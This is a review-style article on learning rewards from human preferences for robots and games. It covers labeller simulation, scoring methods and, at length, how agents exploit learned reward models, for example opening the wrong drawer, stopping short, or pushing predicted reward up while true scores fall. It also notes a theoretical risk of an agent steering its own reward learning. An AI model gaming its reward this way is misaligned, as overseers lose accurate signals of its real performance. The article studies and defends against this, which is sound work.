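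People's answers also depend on how researchers train them and word the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers trained people to judge clips by total reward or by regret, and each kind of training made the matching formula better at predicting their answers. Rewording the question also brought answers closer to the total-reward formula. Researchers can therefore partly control the gap between human and simulated labels, and a result with one set of instructions may not hold with another.

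Tests like these would be cheaper if researchers collected human labels once and shared them. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) provides a labelling platform and crowdsourced datasets for this purpose. Shared labels work well for methods that learn from fixed recordings, but an agent that keeps training soon produces behaviour that nobody has judged.

### Users who want different things

A single written reward can't represent users with different tastes, so researchers simulate several users. Kim and colleagues used 30 simulated users for PREC, their 2026 system that trains one policy for each group of similar users. These users all judge clips by the same three qualities but weight them differently. For two of the robots, the qualities are saving energy, keeping a stable posture and moving with a regular gait.

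If a clip scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5 on these qualities, a user with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives it 0.53, above the threshold of 0.5, and labels it "good". A user who cares mostly about energy, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, gives it 0.45 and labels it "bad". Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips. To imitate human error, the researchers adapted the flaws used in B-Pref and changed 16% of the labels in one test and 28% in another.

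The tests measured the users' average satisfaction, the average among the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls sharply if anyone is very dissatisfied. For three users with satisfaction scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. With three or five groups, PREC scored highest on all three measures for all four robots when the labels were accurate, and it mostly still scored highest when the labels were altered.

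This is good evidence that grouping helps when users vary in the way the simulation assumes. But real users may care about a quality that isn't on the list, or change their minds after living with the robot. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses an even simpler model of disagreement, in which simulated experts are reliable, random or adversarial, and adversarial experts tend to prefer the worse clip. This model fits a task with one correct ranking that someone is trying to sabotage, but not one where two sincere people want different things, such as a fast robot and a quiet one. The 50 real trainers in Ji and Chen's study varied less neatly than this, and combining their judgements by vote still produced the best agents.

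### Ways of scoring an agent

The written reward is exact and quick to calculate, but it measures how well the agent satisfies the formula, which may differ from what people want. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers wanted the character to stay alive, but staying alive didn't add to the score. One of the walking robots trained by Metcalf and colleagues' crowd sometimes had both feet off the ground, so it was technically running rather than walking.

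Dividing by the score of an agent trained on the written reward makes tasks easier to compare, but it can mislead. After one round of labels, the running agents trained on the crowd's labels scored 1.01, although running was the hardest task, probably because the agents trained on the written reward had also learned very little by then. Researchers also often report the interquartile mean, which leaves out roughly the best and worst quarters of the runs. This average is more stable, but it may be the same for a method that fails completely in two runs out of ten as for one that never fails.

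The reward model's score is available even for tasks with no built-in score, such as a backflip. However, the agent is trained to raise this score, so an increase doesn't show that people would like the behaviour more. Ibarz and colleagues saw the reward model's score rise while the game score fell.

Success rates are easy to understand and suit real robots, but a slammed drawer counts as much as one closed gently. They also depend on when researchers measure them. *Residual Reward Models* makes its main comparison on robot-arm tasks as soon as one method succeeds every time in eight of its ten runs. This shows which method learns fastest, but a slower one might catch up later.

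Human judgement is the only direct test of whether people like the result, but it's easy to bias. In DeepMind's live tests, for instance, testers gave weaker agents easier instructions.

| Study | Who gave feedback | Amount of feedback | Repetitions | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors, one researcher | 700 comparisons (robots), 5,500 (Atari) | 1 training run per task | Written reward |
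| Ibarz and colleagues | Contractors | 3,400 or 6,800 comparisons | 1 training run per setting | Game score |
| Lee and colleagues (B-Pref) | Simulated labellers | Varies by task | 10 training runs | Written reward or success rate |
| Hejna and Sadigh | One person | 64 or 100 comparisons | 2 training runs | Success rate |
| Abramson and colleagues | Paid raters | 5.1 million marks | 10 attempts at each of 162 instructions | Human judgement |
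| Metcalf and colleagues | Crowd, 50 people per comparison | 1,000 comparisons | 10 training runs | Written reward |
| Luo, Xu and colleagues (HIL-SERL) | Robot operators | Live corrections | 100 test trials per task | Success rate |
| Kim and colleagues (PREC) | 30 simulated users | 50 or 100 labels per user | 3 sets of users | Simulated satisfaction |

Most of the studies with many training runs used simulated labellers, and most of those with real people trained an agent only once or twice. Metcalf and colleagues' study is the exception. Repeated test trials of one trained policy can't substitute for more training runs.

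### Can users tell whether an update helped?

Human judgement is a useful test only if people can recognise an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether they can, using 280 people and a simple grid game in which the agent collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava. The researchers told participants how many points everything was worth, so each update had a correct evaluation.

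In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected actions they disagreed with. The system then chose the policy that best matched their corrections from a set of policies trained in advance. One group received the new policy automatically. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and could reject the new one. One of these groups compared them on the board where they had just corrected the agent, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

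In the group that had no choice, updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards only 65% of the time. When an update made the agent worse, people who saw the familiar board chose the better policy in only 42.0% of cases, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board with the biggest difference. A demonstration in one familiar situation is therefore a poor test of a general change. People may still have read the demonstration correctly, since some of the harmful updates may have looked better on the familiar board.

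People who saw the familiar board were better at judging the agent on that board. When an update helped there, they were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the biggest difference. They also felt more strongly that the demonstrations showed how their feedback had changed the agent, even though they were worse at detecting harmful updates. Asking users is therefore not a good way to check whether a demonstration was helpful.

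The results may not carry over directly to agents that learn from feedback, because the system switched between finished policies instead of training one further. The system also needed a written reward function to find the board with the biggest difference in score, but people give feedback mostly because nobody has written a good one. Earlier research on explaining agents suggests showing situations where two policies behave most differently, which doesn't require a reward function. Solomon and colleagues didn't test that version, so it is unclear whether it would protect users equally well from harmful updates.

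## What happens when the agent exploits the learned reward?

Participants in Solomon and colleagues' experiment often failed to notice that an update had made the agent worse. Agents that train on a learned reward are especially prone to such updates, because training pushes them toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake.

### Why training finds the errors

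A reward model's predictions are usually reasonable for behaviour similar to the clips people have compared. For unfamiliar behaviour, they can be far too low or far too high, because no labels correct them. A score that is too low does limited harm because the agent avoids that behaviour, but one that is too high leads the agent to seek the behaviour out. This is why, as Liu and colleagues point out in their statistical review, a good fit to the recorded preferences doesn't guarantee good behaviour once the agent is trained to maximise the model's scores.

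Suppose the drawer arm's owner has compared many slams with gentle pushes, and the reward model correctly gives a slam 0 and a gentle push 1. Every attempt the owner saw ended with the drawer shut, so the model learned only that slower is better. In 1% of its attempts, the base policy stops the arm with its fingertip against a half-open drawer, which nobody has judged. Because this is the slowest behaviour of all, the model gives it 2, but the owner would give it −1.

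The table applies the earlier exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, where a smaller β lets the policy move further.

| Policy | Slam | Gentle push | Stop short | Predicted reward | Owner's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| β = 1 | 56% | 39% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| β = 0.5 | 28% | 53% | 19% | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.3% | 12% | 88% | 1.88 | −0.76 |

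At first the arm does improve, although it also stops short five times as often. Then the predicted reward nearly doubles with no benefit to the owner. Finally, the arm hardly ever closes the drawer. The reward model could cause this even if it correctly predicted every answer the owner has given.

### Two early experiments

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their labels at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The labels were simulated, so human error wasn't the cause. According to the researchers, an agent's behaviour shifts as it learns, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so the early clips probably showed many missed balls and very few winning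 shots.

In a harsher test in 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful training runs and used them to train new agents. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, although having a fully trained reward model from the start should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed.

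The same reward models had already helped train good agents, so they weren't simply bad models. The researchers partly blame the timing of the predicted rewards, which matched the game score only roughly over short periods. An agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if the model rewards approaching a key as well as picking it up, the agent may earn the most predicted reward by approaching it repeatedly.

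### Fresh feedback during training

One remedy is to keep asking people about the agent's latest behaviour. Once an exploit takes up a noticeable share of the agent's play, it appears in the clips, people rate it poorly, and the updated reward model gives it a lower score. This worked in Atari, where Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. But even with fresh labels, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

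Most of this evidence comes from a simulated labeller that never overlooks a fault, and people would find the job harder. By the end of training, the schedule called for only about five comparisons, or ten clips, per 100,000 steps. An exploit that fills a tenth of the agent's play would appear in about one of those clips. At the contractors' pace, a full run takes around ten days. A laboratory can pay for that, but the owner of a household robot is unlikely to keep labelling for that long.

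Fresh labels also can't correct a mistake that the labellers keep making. In Atari, for example, more labels of the kind that created the "reward pits" would probably have made them deeper.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) adds a theoretical concern that an agent that learns its reward while optimising it may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn. A drawer arm that could plan this far ahead might avoid behaviour that would lead its owner to ask more of it. The Atari agents maximised the reward model's current predictions and had no built-in way to plan for future labels, so their results provide little evidence about this risk.

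### Asking about the highest scores

Asking people about random clips is an inefficient way to find exploits. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used a success classifier as the reward for a real robot. At regular intervals, a person judged whether the image with the highest predicted chance of success since the last question really showed a success. Only high-scoring images can be false positives, so these questions target the errors that a policy can exploit. Asking about the images with the least certain predictions didn't work very well. In one to four hours, and with only 25 to 75 questions per run, the real robot learned tasks such as draping a cloth and placing books.

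An older method called VICE does not need the questions. *SERL* (2024) explains that VICE adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's examples of failure. Some of these states are real successes, but real successes also appear among the examples of success, so a classifier trained on equal numbers of success and failure examples gives them a probability of about 0.5. A state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success appears only among the failures, so its score falls towards zero.

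If the drawer arm now always stops short, two clips of its current behaviour show the same fault, so the owner's choice between them is uninformative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) therefore compares episodes from the current policy with episodes from a reference policy, which could be an earlier version.

One method starts from a written reward and learns a correction to add to it. Suppose the written reward gives 2 points for stopping short and 1 for a gentle push, but the owner prefers the push. Either raising the push above 2 or lowering the stop below 1 would fix the ranking. The method favours lowering the stop, because exploited rewards are usually too high. On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, it matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch,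 and needed substantially fewer comparisons. The researchers could measure the true reward, so they could check whether the repair worked. But the labels were simulated, so the results don't show how reliably people would spot the faults.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack*, by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the HIL-SERL group), provides the clearest recent measurement of reward exploitation. They fine-tuned policies for a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's predicted probability of success as the reward. The simulator separately recorded which drawer had opened. They then tested the policies on a real arm without further training.

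| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer made the arm better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady progress, as in the second row of the drawer example.

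The usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved opening the wrong drawer, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most of the base policy's failures achieved very little, which made them easy to tell from successes.

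Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same exponential formula as in the drawer example. When training begins to change the policy, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it could replace. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all the base policy's attempts 0.32, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures increased. A mistake can therefore become more common even when the reward model scores it lower than the correct behaviour.

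One way to check for this before training is to run the base policy, label the outcomes, and see whether any serious mistake scores higher than the attempts it competes with. The researchers tested this check on nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. All nine predictions were correct, though they made two of them after training. In one arrangement of a cube-stacking task, the check predicted a problem, and training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, it predicted no problem, and wrong stacks disappeared. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video, compared with 5,040 for one training run. However, someone has to think of the mistake in advance.

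Using a KL penalty to keep the agent close to the base policy only slowed the exploitation. This makes sense because the penalty mainly discourages behaviour that the base policy rarely shows, and the base policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt in seven.

Changing the reward worked better. After each simulated attempt, the researchers put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position, rendered the images again, and scored the new images with Robometer. An arm that had opened the wrong drawer then got no credit for it. This method needs a simulator during training, and it wouldn't help with an arm that stops short in front of the right drawer.

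Liang and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of error by training Robometer on videos paired with the wrong instruction, so that doing the wrong task would earn no reward. These pairs evidently didn't teach it to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on a different object in the same scene. Robometer's training comparisons were generated automatically, so the experiment shows an agent exploiting a learned reward, but not one learned from people's judgements.

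### Making false positives rarer

General vision-language models can be even easier to exploit. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used one to judge from video whether a simulated arm had fitted a nut onto a peg. The predicted reward climbed during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often predicted success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut.

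One remedy is to rewrite the model's instruction before training begins. A second model proposes new wordings, and the system keeps those that produce better answers on a few demonstrations, giving 100 times as much weight to avoiding false positives as to recognising real successes. On a can-moving task, the model wrongly accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips with the original instruction. With the new one, it accepted none but missed 31.2% of real successes. This trade is sensible because missed successes slow learning, while false positives give the agent something to exploit.

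A learned reward that gives no false positives on demonstrations can still give them when a policy is trained to maximize it. The rise in true success later in training is better evidence against exploitation. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success test. After around 100 episodes, its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with the original instruction.

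### Disagreement as a warning sign

If several reward models disagree about a behaviour, their scores for it are probably unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses a related signal, reducing the weight of a reward when several value estimates disagree or when simulated annotators do. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds. Singha measured the exploitation but explicitly assumed that larger errors come with more disagreement.

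Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this can fail. Suppose J models make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then:

variance of the average score's error = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With three models, σ² = 1 and independent errors, the error of the average is 0.33 and the disagreement between models is 0.67. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error of the average rises to 0.93 and the disagreement falls to 0.07, so disagreement gives the weakest warning when the average is least reliable. At this correlation, even a hundred models would reduce the error only to 0.90. The scores alone cannot reveal an error that the models share, because they would be the same if the behaviour really were that good. Detecting a shared error takes outside information, such as a person's judgement.

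Afrin and Shihab tested their theory on language-model judges, but the drawer experiment is a likely example in robotics. RoboReward also gave high scores to wrong-drawer failures, and training on it raised the rate of those failures by 11.6 percentage points. Both reward models started from the same family of pretrained models, Qwen3-VL, so averaging them would probably have preserved the mistake.

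Some methods instead encourage the agent to seek disagreement. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) adds a bonus for states on which the reward models disagree, and Nabail and colleagues also direct their agent towards uncertain behaviour. This is reasonable while people are still labelling, since they may soon judge what the agent finds. Without new labels, the same bonus would lead the agent to states where the reward predictions are least reliable.

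### Precautions whose effect is assumed

Robot studies often take precautions against exploitation without measuring how much remains. For some tasks, HIL-SERL gives its success detector extra examples of images it might misjudge. *PAKT* (2026) does this more systematically, with about 3,000 images of failure and 1,500 of success per task. The failures include parts only half inserted and a memory card touching the wrong slot. The detector then stays frozen while the policy trains. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge attempts and has a setting that makes its judgments more or less conservative.

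These measures are sensible, since a policy is likely to find near misses. But people choose the examples before training, and the policy may later produce a failure that nobody thought to stage. High success rates in final tests are indirect evidence that a detector stayed reliable, but only if something other than the detector counted the successes. To test this directly, a person could check a sample of the attempts that the detector accepted late in training.
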